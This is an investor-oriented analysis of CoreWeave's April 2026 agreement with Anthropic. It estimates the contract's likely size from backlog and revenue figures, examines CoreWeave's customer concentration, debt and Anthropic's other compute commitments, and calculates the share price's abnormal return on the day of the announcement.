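# CoreWeave's April 2026 Anthropic deal: the share price reaction and the company's dependence on a few customers

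## How CoreWeave makes money and how dependence on customers is measured

CoreWeave is an American company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). It fills data centers with graphics processing units (GPUs) from the chipmaker Nvidia and sells access to them over the internet to developers, who use them to train and run AI models. The company began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, launched its cloud service in 2020 and went public on the Nasdaq exchange in March 2025 at $40 a share. Like Nebius and Lambda, it is a neocloud, a cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips. The hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run much larger clouds for all kinds of computing.

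A few customers have long supplied most of CoreWeave's revenue. On April 10, 2026, the company announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, the AI lab (a company that mainly builds AI models) behind Claude, and its shares closed 10.87% higher that day. One reason for investors to care about the deal was customer concentration, the share of a company's revenue, or of its contracted future revenue, that comes from its few largest customers. Concentration is hard to measure at CoreWeave because much of the revenue under contract will come from data centers that are not yet running, and the table of large customers in the company's accounts gives each customer's share without naming the customer.

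### From a signature to a monthly bill

A large customer first signs a master services agreement, which sets the general terms, and then one or more order forms, which commit it to pay for capacity over several years. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to US regulators for January to March 2026, describes recent orders from OpenAI and Meta as commitments to pay "up to" a given sum, so the headline value of a contract is a maximum.

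Once it has an order, CoreWeave borrows, mainly through delayed draw term loans, which lenders pay out in stages as CoreWeave builds. A CoreWeave subsidiary pledges the customer contract and the equipment that will serve it. The customer's payments repay the loan, and CoreWeave keeps the cash left over. These contract-backed loans stood at $11.8 billion at the end of March 2026. The customers behind them are generally investment grade (rated BBB- or Baa3 or higher), which means that rating agencies consider a default unlikely. The customer's identity matters even before the first chip arrives because lenders rely on the customer's credit as well as CoreWeave's.

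CoreWeave's parent company also sells unsecured bonds, which are not backed by any particular contract or asset. It had $6.4 billion of them outstanding at the same date. Even when CoreWeave pledges a contract to secure a loan, the lender may also have a claim on the rest of the company. In its results for April to June 2026, CoreWeave (2026) classed only $3.7 billion of its $35.1 billion of debt as non-recourse, meaning that the lender can claim nothing beyond the pledged assets.

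CoreWeave spends first on chips, and all of its GPUs come from Nvidia because its customers' contracts require it. It buys components through individual purchase orders and has no long-term agreement that guarantees supply. It mostly leases buildings and power from data center developers, often for many years and for a fixed amount of capacity. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported $34 billion of payments on leases that had not yet begun. For some new sites, CoreWeave expects to sign long-term power contracts before it has found a customer.

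Once the machines are running, CoreWeave bills the customer, typically monthly, and records revenue as it supplies the capacity. It also bills for some work in advance, and at the end of March 2026 it had $7.5 billion of deferred revenue, which is the amount billed for service not yet provided. Even so, CoreWeave spends money long before it receives most of the income. In the first three months of 2026, it paid $7.7 billion for property and equipment and earned $2.1 billion in revenue.

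### What a take-or-pay contract guarantees

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for the capacity it reserves, even if it does not use it. Suppose a lab reserves a cluster of chips for $100 million a month, a training run is delayed, and 40% of the chips sit idle. The lab still owes $100 million. But if CoreWeave has only half the cluster ready on the starting date, the take-or-pay terms do not require the lab to pay for the missing half, because CoreWeave has not yet made it available.

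Customer commitments of this kind supplied 98% of CoreWeave's revenue for July to September, the same share as a year earlier, according to the company's November 12, 2026 filing as cited in *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an article for the investor site Second Order by TKN. The rest came from on-demand customers, who rent without a long commitment.

So if a customer uses CoreWeave's chips less during the contract, the customer bears most of the loss. CoreWeave still bears other risks. If a customer cannot or will not pay, CoreWeave gets only what it can recover from that customer, despite the clause. CoreWeave also owes credits if service falls below the agreed availability. When the contract ends, the customer can move to a competitor or to its own data centers, and CoreWeave warns investors about both possibilities.

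At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave expected to earn all of its contracted revenue within seven years, but its lease on a campus under development in New Jersey will run for fifteen. The company will need new contracts to cover the later years, possibly for chips that are several generations old by then. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in August 2026 that even older chips were renting at prices last seen years before (Fortune, 2026). That is somewhat reassuring, but he was speaking during a shortage, so it is weak evidence about prices in the 2030s.

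### Backlog and remaining performance obligations

CoreWeave publishes two totals for revenue still to come. One, remaining performance obligations, is the measure defined by accounting standards. It starts with the price of everything customers have committed to buy and CoreWeave has not yet supplied. CoreWeave then subtracts estimates for service credits, revenue it may lose through late delivery, and capacity it has the right to resell to someone else.

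Backlog is CoreWeave's own measure. It adds to remaining performance obligations other amounts that CoreWeave estimates it will earn under committed contracts, and all of it depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity and keeping it available. The gap between the two totals varies. On its November 2025 earnings call, CoreWeave (2025) reported remaining performance obligations of $50 billion and a backlog of $55.6 billion. At the end of March 2026, the figures were $98.8 billion and $99.4 billion.

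| Quarter ending | Revenue ($ million) | Backlog at quarter's end ($ billion) | Change in backlog over the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,365 | 55.6 | +85% |
| December 2025 | over 1,440 | 66.8 | +20% |
| March 2026 | 2,078 | 99.4 | +49% |
| June 2026 | 2,575 | about 104 | +5% |
| September 2026 | 3,661 | about 132.5 | +27% |

The figures come from CoreWeave's filings and results releases, some of them through press reports. The latest backlog figure, for example, is from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Revenue for December 2025 is a minimum because it is based on CoreWeave's announcement that it had reached $5 billion for the year, of which it had earned $3,559 million in the first nine months.

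CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% in the year to September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, The Next Web), and its backlog rose 138%. The company was thus turning existing contracts into revenue at a good rate while signing new ones.

CoreWeave's new commitments arrive unevenly. Leaving revisions aside, backlog at the end of a quarter equals backlog at the start, plus new commitments, minus the revenue earned from existing commitments. By that calculation, new commitments were roughly $35 billion in January to March 2026, $7 billion in April to June and $32 billion in July to September. The April to June figure is low partly because it leaves out more than $25 billion of net new commitments that CoreWeave added early in the following quarter. If those had been signed a few weeks earlier, the June backlog would have been nearly a quarter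 larger. Comparisons between adjacent quarters, and any customer's share of the total, are therefore sensitive to signing dates.

### Why backlog depends on delivery

At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave expected to recognize 36% of its remaining performance obligations (about $36 billion) as revenue within two years, 39% (about $39 billion) in the two years after that, and the rest (about $25 billion) by the end of the seventh year. The first portion averages $4.4 billion a quarter, more than twice CoreWeave's revenue in the quarter just ended. To meet that timetable, it has to bring a lot of new capacity into service quickly.

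In June 2026 CoreWeave had contracts for about 3.7 gigawatts of electrical power and was actively using 1.5, which shows how much capacity it had yet to bring into use. Fortune reported in August that its near-term capacity was effectively sold out. When capacity is sold out, a new customer contract adds to backlog immediately but does little for the next quarter's revenue, which depends on how fast CoreWeave and its landlords can finish buildings.

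In November 2025, for example, CoreWeave reported that its backlog had nearly doubled in three months. On the same day, it cut its revenue forecast for the year to between $5.05 billion and $5.15 billion because one outside data center supplier was running late. According to StatementDog's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese-language record of the earnings call, the contracts kept their full value and the affected revenue moved into the first quarter of 2026. The delay did limited damage, but it involved only one supplier and lasted only months. CoreWeave says in its filings that late delivery could also mean it never earns some of the money.

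### Share of revenue and share of backlog

Outsiders can measure CoreWeave's dependence on a customer by that customer's share of revenue (what customers have already bought) or of backlog (what they have promised to buy). A new contract adds to backlog months or years before it has much effect on revenue. Backlog also depends on contract length, so a customer with six years left on its contract accounts for far more of it than one that pays the same amount each month but has one year left.

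A customer's share of revenue can differ widely from its share of backlog, as a hypothetical company shows. Last year the company had revenue of $10 billion, $7 billion from customer X and $3 billion from customer Y, and both contracts run for one more year at the same rate. It now signs customer Z for $5 billion a year over six years, starting next year. X accounted for 70% of last year's revenue but makes up only 17.5% of the $40 billion backlog, while Z makes up 75%. An analyst who tracked only X would conclude that the company no longer depended on a dominant customer, when it now depends on Z instead.

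Each customer's share of the backlog is also harder to find, because CoreWeave's note on remaining performance obligations contains a total and a timetable but no split by customer. Outsiders have to estimate the shares from executives' remarks and the announced sizes of contracts. Dividing a contract's announced size by the current backlog can overstate the customer's share, because the announced size is a maximum and CoreWeave may already have earned part of it.

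### The 10% rule and the lettered customers

Under US accounting standards, a company must report each customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue, though it need not name them. CoreWeave does this in a short table of percentages for customers A to D, with an asterisk in place of any figure below 10%. The percentages had shifted considerably by late 2026, as a later section discusses.

The threshold is 10% of revenue, so it changes as revenue does. It was $257.5 million in the June 2026 quarter and $366.1 million in the September quarter. A customer at the threshold in June could have spent 40% more in September and still have dropped out of the table. One customer identified only by a letter did drop out in September, but as Sean points out, this doesn't prove that its spending fell.

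CoreWeave warns under the table that the letters may stand for different customers than in a previous period. Within a single filing, though, each letter probably stands for the same customer throughout. The March 2026 filing also uses the letters to show who owed CoreWeave money, listing A, B and C at the end of March and A and D at the end of December 2025. If CoreWeave had assigned the letters afresh for each date, the December customers would be A and B. Sean is therefore probably too strict in declining to treat Customer A in the 2025 column as the same company as Customer A in the 2026 column beside it. Sean's caution is right for comparisons between filings, where there is no such evidence that the letters stay the same.

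CoreWeave names some customers elsewhere in its filings. In its discussion of risks, it describes large orders from OpenAI and Meta and says it expects both to be significant customers, but it doesn't match either to a lettered label such as Customer A. Identifying Customer A requires information from outside the table, namely the dates and sizes of known contracts and the customers' own disclosures.

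## The Anthropic agreement: what was signed and how large it can be

On April 10, 2026, CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic without giving its price, exact length or computing capacity (CoreWeave, 2026). The work would begin with a phased build-out that had "the potential to expand over time", and CoreWeave expected the first capacity to come online later in 2026. Anthropic would use the capacity to develop its Claude models and run them for customers.

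Michael Intrator said the same day that Anthropic would get several types of Nvidia chips in US data centers, and he called the deal a "multibillion-dollar contract", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). "Multibillion" normally means at least $2 billion, but the companies declined to give precise financial terms. The possible expansion is not a commitment and adds nothing to backlog until Anthropic signs for it.

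### "Nine of the leading ten"

CoreWeave also wrote that, with Anthropic included, nine of the ten leading AI model providers now used its platform. It did not list the ten or explain how it had ranked them. In CoreWeave's *CRWV Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Intrator narrowed the claim to nine of the ten "AI leaders outside of China", but again did not list them.

The count is a poor guide to customer concentration because a lab with a small account adds as much to it as one with a contract worth billions. CoreWeave's platform also includes tools for training and evaluating models from Weights & Biases, which it bought in 2025, so a developer could in principle count as a customer without renting many chips. In January to March 2026, the quarter in which Intrator said CoreWeave had added Anthropic, one customer supplied 45% of CoreWeave's revenue and another 20%. If the claim is correct,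 Anthropic had been one of only two developers in CoreWeave's top ten that were not yet customers.

### What the two companies have filed

CoreWeave has publicized the deal but left it out of its formal filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus, the document required before a public share sale, with everything its partners had filed with US regulators that year. It counted eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Each side named the other in four of them (Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX), but neither did in CoreWeave's case. That relationship appeared only in an investor presentation and in press releases that CoreWeave had "furnished" to the regulator, which carries less legal liability than filing.

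CoreWeave's accounts for the March quarter are consistent with that finding. The note on events after the end of March covers bond sales, a share sale and a loan repayment but not Anthropic. Descriptions of Anthropic's computing suppliers are also consistent with it. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) drew on the original prospectus and described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the three main cloud suppliers, with SpaceX as a further source. In a funding announcement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic listed recently added capacity from Amazon, from Google and Broadcom, and from SpaceX, but none from CoreWeave.

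CoreWeave's discussion of risks names OpenAI and Meta but not Anthropic. This is mild evidence that Anthropic's order is smaller than theirs, since CoreWeave would have had the same reason to name Anthropic if its order were as large. The omission doesn't cast doubt on the contract's existence.

### The largest the contract can be

CoreWeave's backlog gives a rough upper limit on the agreement's price, but that limit depends on when CoreWeave began counting the contract. In its results release for January to March, CoreWeave (2026) listed the Anthropic agreement among the quarter's highlights, although it announced the deal on April 10. It did the same with Meta's $21 billion order, which it said was signed in March. The Anthropic agreement therefore probably entered the backlog by the end of March, but the following quarter is worth checking too.

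The table shows new commitments, calculated from backlog and revenue as before. For now, the calculation leaves out contracts that customers cancelled or reduced, whose value would have to be added back. It also assumes that commitments supplied 98% of revenue in both quarters, the figure CoreWeave gave for the first. CoreWeave's *2Q26 Results* (2026) gives the June backlog as $104.2 billion. Jane Street, a trading firm, added $6 billion of capacity in the March quarter, according to Intrator.

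| $ billion | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in backlog | 32.6 | 4.8 |
| Revenue earned from commitments | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| New commitments, if nobody cancelled | 34.6 | 7.3 |
| Less Meta's order | 21.0 | – |
| Less Jane Street's order | 6.0 | – |
| Left for Anthropic and all other customers | 7.6 | 7.3 |

So if no customer cancelled or cut back, the contract was worth at most about $7.6 billion, whichever quarter CoreWeave first counted it in.

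That condition may well not hold for the March quarter. Intrator told analysts that CoreWeave had signed more than $40 billion of new commitments, at least $5 billion more than the change in backlog implies. Either customers cancelled or reduced some older contracts, or some of the new commitments have not entered the backlog. A changed contract may explain why CoreWeave moved $1.3 billion from deferred revenue to "customer liabilities" during the quarter. A company might do that if it expected to return the money, but CoreWeave gave no reason.

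A safer estimate starts from the $40 billion. Subtracting Meta's $21 billion order and the Jane Street order leaves about $13 billion for all other orders signed that quarter. That $13 billion also includes Meta's other orders and those from the trading firm Hudson River Trading, so the Anthropic contract is probably worth a good deal less.

Anthropic's contract could also be larger than these figures suggest. "More than $40 billion" might mean $42 billion. Meta's and Jane Street's orders may have entered CoreWeave's total at less than their announced value, which would leave more room for Anthropic. If the June quarter is the right one after all, every $1 billion of cancellations in that quarter would raise its ceiling by $1 billion. The method also counts only what Anthropic has firmly committed to pay. Accounting rules generally exclude revenue that a customer could cancel without penalty,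 so a contract that is easy to exit could have a much higher headline value than the amount in the backlog.

Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's chief financial officer, said that AI companies and labs without an investment-grade rating made up less than 30% of the March backlog, or under $29.8 billion. If CoreWeave puts Anthropic in that group, as seems likely, then Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and the rest of the group together account for less than that amount. This sets a looser limit on the size of the Anthropic deal, but one that doesn't depend on how many contracts customers cancelled.

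A deal worth $2 billion to $13 billion would equal 2% to 13% of the March backlog. Agrawal said contracts for new capacity average about five years. If the revenue were spread evenly over that period, the deal would bring in $100 million to $650 million a quarter.

In August, CoreWeave forecast that it would end 2026 with annualized revenue of $18.5 billion to $19.5 billion. At that rate, a customer would need to spend about $475 million a quarter to reach the 10% threshold for disclosure. Anthropic's contract would have to be worth roughly $9.5 billion over five years to meet that threshold, and more if CoreWeave kept growing. This contract alone may never put Anthropic in the table of large customers.

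### Whether delivery has begun

As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that any of the capacity was running or that Anthropic had enlarged its order. The first phase may have started without an announcement. But Intrator had warned in the spring that commitments signed in the March quarter would mostly contribute to CoreWeave's 2027 targets, and CoreWeave had already sold most of its 2026 capacity.

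In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on August 11, Agrawal said the company had begun delivering on contracts making up more than half of the backlog. He expected that share to pass two thirds of the June backlog by the end of the year. Up to a third could then still be in contracts on which delivery had not begun, and Anthropic's might be among them. If capacity comes online in the autumn, the first full quarter of revenue from it will be October to December at the earliest, which CoreWeave will report in 2027.

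An expansion is harder to rule out. In their prepared remarks in August, the executives did not mention Anthropic or name any customer behind the $25 billion of commitments added early in the September quarter. The backlog method cannot usefully limit the size of an expansion, because new commitments that quarter were large enough to include one of almost any plausible size.

### Who depends on whom

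CoreWeave was an early and fairly small part of Anthropic's rush to buy compute. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributed the rush to unexpected demand for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork. By the time of the amended prospectus, Anthropic's commitments of every kind had reached about $895.4 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

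After the CoreWeave deal, Anthropic also turned to several smaller cloud companies. Early in August it committed $10 billion to Volta, a startup that had only just launched (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). Three weeks later it signed a $45 billion agreement with the British company Nscale, which covers a campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*, reported the Lambda agreement on September 1. The Akamai deal is of a different kind, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*, linked it to rising demand for ordinary processors (CPUs).

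| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment ($ billion) | Terms or role |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | about $16.5 billion a year |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | through 2029; either side can leave early |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | Anthropic's primary cloud provider |
| Nscale | 45 | six years |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | one of three main cloud suppliers |
| Lambda | 35 | six years |
| Akamai | 11.6 | seven years |
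| Volta | 10 | six years |
| CoreWeave | 2 to 13 (estimate) | multi-year, in phases |

The figures for the three largest suppliers and Microsoft come from Anthropic's prospectus. Some are minimums and SpaceX's is a maximum, so they are not strictly comparable, but the differences between them are large enough that this doesn't matter much. Even at $13 billion, CoreWeave would account for about 1.5% of Anthropic's total committed spending.

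Anthropic could also replace CoreWeave more easily than most buyers. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to spread its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic still needs capacity from someone, and even a small supplier is useful in a shortage, but no single neocloud has much bargaining power over it.

The contract matters more to CoreWeave, because it could be about a tenth of the company's backlog. Agrawal said in August that several customers wanted each GPU that CoreWeave brought online, and that the company had raised prices by about 25% in July. If Anthropic walked away during such a shortage, CoreWeave could probably rent the chips to someone else, perhaps for more, but it could not count on that in a glut.

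Some other suppliers depend far more on Anthropic. *Adding it Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, divides Anthropic's yearly commitment to each supplier by that supplier's revenue. The result was about 39% for Akamai, 63% for SpaceX and roughly 23 times revenue for Nscale, compared with 4.1% for Alphabet, Google's parent company, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. The companies at 39% or above had all named Anthropic in a filing that year, as had Amazon, but Alphabet and Microsoft had not.

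This pattern is not a reliable guide to the size of the CoreWeave deal, although CoreWeave has not named Anthropic either. It covers only seven companies, none of them between 4.1% and 39%, and CoreWeave probably falls in that gap. A contract of $2 billion to $13 billion over five years is worth $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion a year, or 3% to 20% of the roughly $13 billion that CoreWeave expects to earn in 2026, according to its latest forecast in EconoTimes. Cape Fear is right to conclude that the missing disclosure leaves the deal's size uncertain.

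### How firmly Anthropic has committed elsewhere

Contracts with large headline values in this market can carry very different obligations. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out AI data centers, are among the easiest to leave. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* reports the terms of the first contract, citing documents for SpaceX's share listing. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, and either company can end the contract on 90 days' written notice.

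Cape Fear Advisors adds in *Anthropic, Amended* that neither side can give notice until an initial period ends, in January 2027 for the first SpaceX agreement and March 2027 for the second. After that, SpaceX can count on only about three months of payments at a time. For the first contract, that is $3.75 billion out of more than $40 billion over the full term.

Anthropic's contract with Lambda has no notice period, but $34.9 billion of the commitment, nearly all of it, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Nscale must make its "best efforts" to obtain financing. Across all suppliers, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 24% of the total, can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects to pay about $4.3 billion of that sum by the end of September 2027.

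CoreWeave and Anthropic have not published their terms, which may resemble either of these contracts or neither. An exit clause like SpaceX's would leave CoreWeave with little firm revenue beyond the notice period and make it hard to raise a long loan against the contract. A condition like Lambda's would add less risk, because under take-or-pay terms customers already owe nothing for capacity that CoreWeave fails to provide. Judging by CoreWeave's contracts with other customers, which are usually long, a 90-day exit would be unusual.

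### Whether Anthropic can pay

According to Forlini, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in April to June 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Its revenue rose 47% the next quarter, to just under $17.0 billion. At the highest estimate here, $650 million a quarter, the CoreWeave contract would have taken less than 4% of that.

Computing costs grew faster than revenue. Cape Fear calculates that they took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the September quarter, up from 48 cents in the June quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The short-term computing costs it significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. The loss therefore came partly from a temporary need for expensive capacity, which long contracts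 of the kind CoreWeave usually signs can help reduce.

The commitments are the greater worry. They total $895.4 billion, about thirteen years of revenue at the September quarter's pace. Some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years, so the total is a poor guide to how much is due soon. But Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of it in the twelve months after September 2026, and four quarters at the September level would bring in only $67.8 billion. Anthropic has to keep growing or keep raising money to meet its commitments.

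Anthropic's revenue will probably grow. Cape Fear projected revenue over those four quarters of $193.6 billion if Anthropic keeps up the September quarter's growth rate, and $81.7 billion if growth slows sharply. The lower figure would cover the payments but leave only about $12 billion for salaries and everything else. Anthropic can also raise money from investors. For its November 2026 share listing, it set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, above the $58.90 investors paid in its May and June funding round (adjusted for a later share split).

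If Anthropic ran short of money, it would have less costly options than defaulting on CoreWeave. Cape Fear expects Anthropic to give up SpaceX's capacity first, because it costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. Cutting it would save more in one month than CoreWeave could plausibly be charging for a year.

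## The share price on April 10, 2026

CoreWeave's shares closed at $92.00 on Thursday, April 9, 2026, and at $102.00 the next day, when it announced the Anthropic agreement. The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, April 10* (2026) reported a gain of 10.87% on volume of 78.7 million shares, against a three-month average of 27.1 million. The S&P 500 fell 0.10% that day. CoreWeave's gain added about $5.3 billion to its market value, which is more than the contract alone is likely to earn for shareholders.

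### Why reports gave different gains

News reports put the day's gain at between 4% and 13%, mainly because they came out at different times. The prices below are from Stoculator's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV) NASDAQ* (2026), except for prices at specific times of day, which are from Moadel's *CoreWeave Rockets 12% on Anthropic Deal* (2026).

| Point in the day | Price ($) | Change from the April 9 close |
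|---|---|---|
| Opening | 93.44 | +1.6% |
| High, reached by 11:00 a.m. | 105.90 | +15.1% |
| Afternoon | about 103 | +12% |
| Close | 102.00 | +10.87% |

The Reuters story *CoreWeave strikes AI cloud deal with Anthropic, shares rise* (Sophia, 2026) reported the lowest figure, a gain of about 4% in early trading. It is time-stamped 7:58 a.m., so this was probably before the exchange opened. Later that day, *CoreWeave strikes AI cloud deal with Anthropic, shares surge* (Sophia, 2026) reported a gain of more than 13%. Moadel's 12% is the afternoon gain, and Bloomberg Law's 11% is the closing gain, rounded. None of these reports included the peak gain of 15.1%.

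CoreWeave's shares opened $1.44 higher and made the rest of their $10 gain during the session, with the price peaking in the first ninety minutes. If the announcement was already public at the opening and was the only cause, I would expect a larger gain at the opening. Michael Intrator's remark on Bloomberg Television that the contract was worth billions may have added to the rise, but Bloomberg Law did not report what time he made it.

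### The abnormal return

An abnormal return is the part of a share's price change that the wider market does not explain. The usual calculation is:

abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

Beta is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%.

CoreWeave's beta is hard to estimate because the company has been public only briefly. Options Analysis Suite's *CRWV* (2026) gave it as 7.32 in October 2026, which is almost certainly too high. Beta equals the share's typical swing relative to the market's, multiplied by the correlation between the two. CoreWeave's shares typically swing by about 7% a day and the S&P 500 by around 1%, so a beta above 7 would require the two to be almost perfectly correlated. The table includes 7.32 as an extreme case, alongside more ordinary values of 1 and 2. It also shows the result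 with the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies and rose 0.35% that day.

| Beta | Abnormal return against the S&P 500 | Abnormal return against the Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.97% | 10.52% |
| 2 | 11.07% | 10.17% |
| 7.32 | 11.60% | 8.31% |

With a reasonable beta, the abnormal return was between 10% and 11%, almost the same as the actual gain, because the market hardly moved.

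### How unusual the day was

CoreWeave's shares rose 10.87% on April 10, a gain that would be remarkable for most large companies, but they often move this much. Ticker League's *CoreWeave (CRWV)* (2026) covers 287 trading days, from March 31, 2025 to May 20, 2026. The standard deviation of the daily change, a measure of its typical size, was 7.277%, and the shares moved by more than 3% on 59.9% of days. The April 10 gain was the 18th largest, and ten falls were larger than 10.87%, so the shares moved at least that far on about one day in ten.

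That period includes the volatile months just after the company went public, which makes April 10 look more ordinary than it was. By the spring of 2026, traders expected smaller swings. Option prices on April 6 implied an annual volatility of 92.57%, according to AlphaQuery's *CoreWeave Inc. (CRWV)* (2026). Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an expected daily swing of 5.8%. The daily changes from March 9 to April 9, calculated from Stoculator's prices, had a standard deviation of 5.1%.

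The abnormal return of 11.07% is 1.5 times the swing over the whole period, 1.9 times the swing that option traders expected and 2.2 times the swing of the previous month. Statisticians usually want a ratio of about 2 before they rule out chance, so the price change alone is borderline evidence that the news had an effect. The timing and the heavy trading are stronger evidence.

The shares were already rising before the Anthropic announcement. They closed at $69.15 on March 30 and gained 33% over the next seven trading days. The 12.03% rise on March 31 was larger than the rise on the day of the announcement.

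### What the contract would have to earn

At the end of March, CoreWeave had 428 million Class A shares and 104 million Class B shares outstanding. A gain of $10 on each of those 532 million shares comes to $5.3 billion. (The count at the end of April was 546 million, but that includes shares CoreWeave sold later in the month.)

A contract adds to the value of a company's shares through profit, which is much smaller than revenue. Suppose the Anthropic contract brings in the same amount each year for five years, and CoreWeave keeps 20% of it after running costs, wear on the chips, interest and tax. Investors discount future profit because it is worth less than profit today. A rate of 12% a year is reasonable, since CoreWeave was paying 9.75% on new unsecured bonds and shareholders should expect more because lenders are paid first. At that rate, $1 a year for five years is worth $3.60 today.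 A $13 billion contract, the top of the range estimated earlier, would bring in $2.6 billion a year, leave a profit of $520 million a year and be worth about $1.9 billion to shareholders now.

| Contract size ($ billion) | Value today at a 10% margin ($ billion) | At a 20% margin | At a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 7.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 13 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Even the most generous combination accounts for only about half of the $5.3 billion. To justify all of it, the contract would have to be worth about $37 billion at a 20% margin, slightly more than Meta's two announced orders combined. At a 10% margin, it would have to be worth $74 billion.

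Even a 20% margin is optimistic. From January to March 2026, the cost of revenue took 34% of CoreWeave's revenue, and technology and infrastructure took another 61%. That left about 4% before sales, administration, interest and tax, and the company lost $740 million overall. Some of those costs probably came from new sites that were not yet earning much, so a mature contract should have a higher margin than the company as a whole. However, no public evidence shows that it would reach 30%.

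Investors may have been paying for more than the contract. They may have expected Anthropic to expand the order or other labs to sign with CoreWeave too. They may also have decided that one more large customer made CoreWeave safer, because its revenue would be less concentrated in a few customers.

A small change in perceived risk can move a share price a lot. In the simplest valuation formula, a share is worth next year's payout to shareholders divided by the difference between the return they require and the growth rate they expect. If that difference is 5 percentage points, narrowing it to about 4.5 raises the price by 10.87%. CoreWeave pays no dividend and makes a loss, so the formula only illustrates how small a change in investors' views could produce a rise of that size.

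### The Meta order and the April note sales

CoreWeave had released a lot of other news that week. On April 9 it announced that Meta had ordered a further $21 billion of capacity. Its shares rose only 3.49% that day, on a volume of 65 million, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, April 9* (2026). The S&P 500 gained 0.61%, so the abnormal return was 2.3%, assuming a beta of 2. During the day the price ranged from 4.6% below the previous close to 6.8% above it.

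New borrowing is one likely reason for the muted response. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed the same day, announced plans to sell $1.25 billion of ordinary notes (bonds) and $3.0 billion of convertible notes. The company then increased both sales. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on CoreWeave's Debt Offerings Totaling US$5.25 Billion* (2026) described them as probably the largest simultaneous high-yield and convertible sales ever. The law firm was advising the banks on the sale, but $5.25 billion was a large amount for a company then worth about $49 billion.

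| | Ordinary notes | Convertible notes |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1.75 billion | $3.5 billion, with an option for $0.5 billion more |
| Interest | 9.75% a year | 1.75% a year |
| Repayment due | October 2031 | October 2032 |
| Right to convert | none | at about $119.60 a share |

The ordinary notes pay a high rate because they are unsecured. CoreWeave sold them at face value (CoreWeave, 2026). Holders of the convertible notes accept far less interest because they may gain from a rise in the share price. Each $1,000 note converts into 8.3612 shares (CoreWeave, 2026), so the $3.5 billion of convertible notes could become 29.3 million new shares, about 5.5% of the number outstanding. The buyers later exercised in full their option to buy more notes, which brought the total to $4.0 billion.

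Shareholders often dislike a convertible sale because it may dilute their stake. Many buyers of convertible notes also sell the company's shares short as a hedge, which pushes the price down. Both effects could have held the share price back on April 9. Once the company had sold the notes, on better terms than skeptical investors would have given it, some of the delayed enthusiasm for Meta's order may have raised the price on April 10.

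The capped calls, another part of the convertible sale, could have pushed the price up. CoreWeave spent $492 million in all on these contracts, under which banks cover the cost of conversion as the share price rises from $119.60 to $230. The banks protect themselves by buying shares or similar instruments, and CoreWeave warned that this could lift the share price around the time it set the terms. The capped calls it bought at that point covered 29.3 million shares, and the banks would normally need to buy only a fraction of those at first. Purchases of that size are enough to matter on a day when 78.7 million shares changed hands, but the note buyers' short sales put pressure in the opposite direction, and the sizes of the banks' purchases and the short sales are unknown.

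CoreWeave set the conversion price 30% above the April 9 close of $92. One day later the shares were at $102, and the conversion price was only 17% above them. If CoreWeave had set the same 30% premium over $102, the conversion price would have been $132.60, and full conversion would have created about 2.9 million fewer shares, diluting existing shareholders less.

The Meta and Anthropic announcements came a day apart, so the two orders can reasonably be valued together. The shares gained $13.10 over April 9 and 10, or about $7.0 billion in market value. If Meta spends its $21 billion evenly from 2027 to 2032, its order is worth about $2.6 billion to shareholders today at a 20% margin and a 12% discount rate. A $13 billion Anthropic contract brings the total to $4.5 billion. At a 30% margin the total is $6.8 billion, close to the actual gain. The two-day rise is therefore easier to justify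 than the rise on April 10 alone, but only if the Anthropic contract is large and the margin is well above any that CoreWeave has reported.

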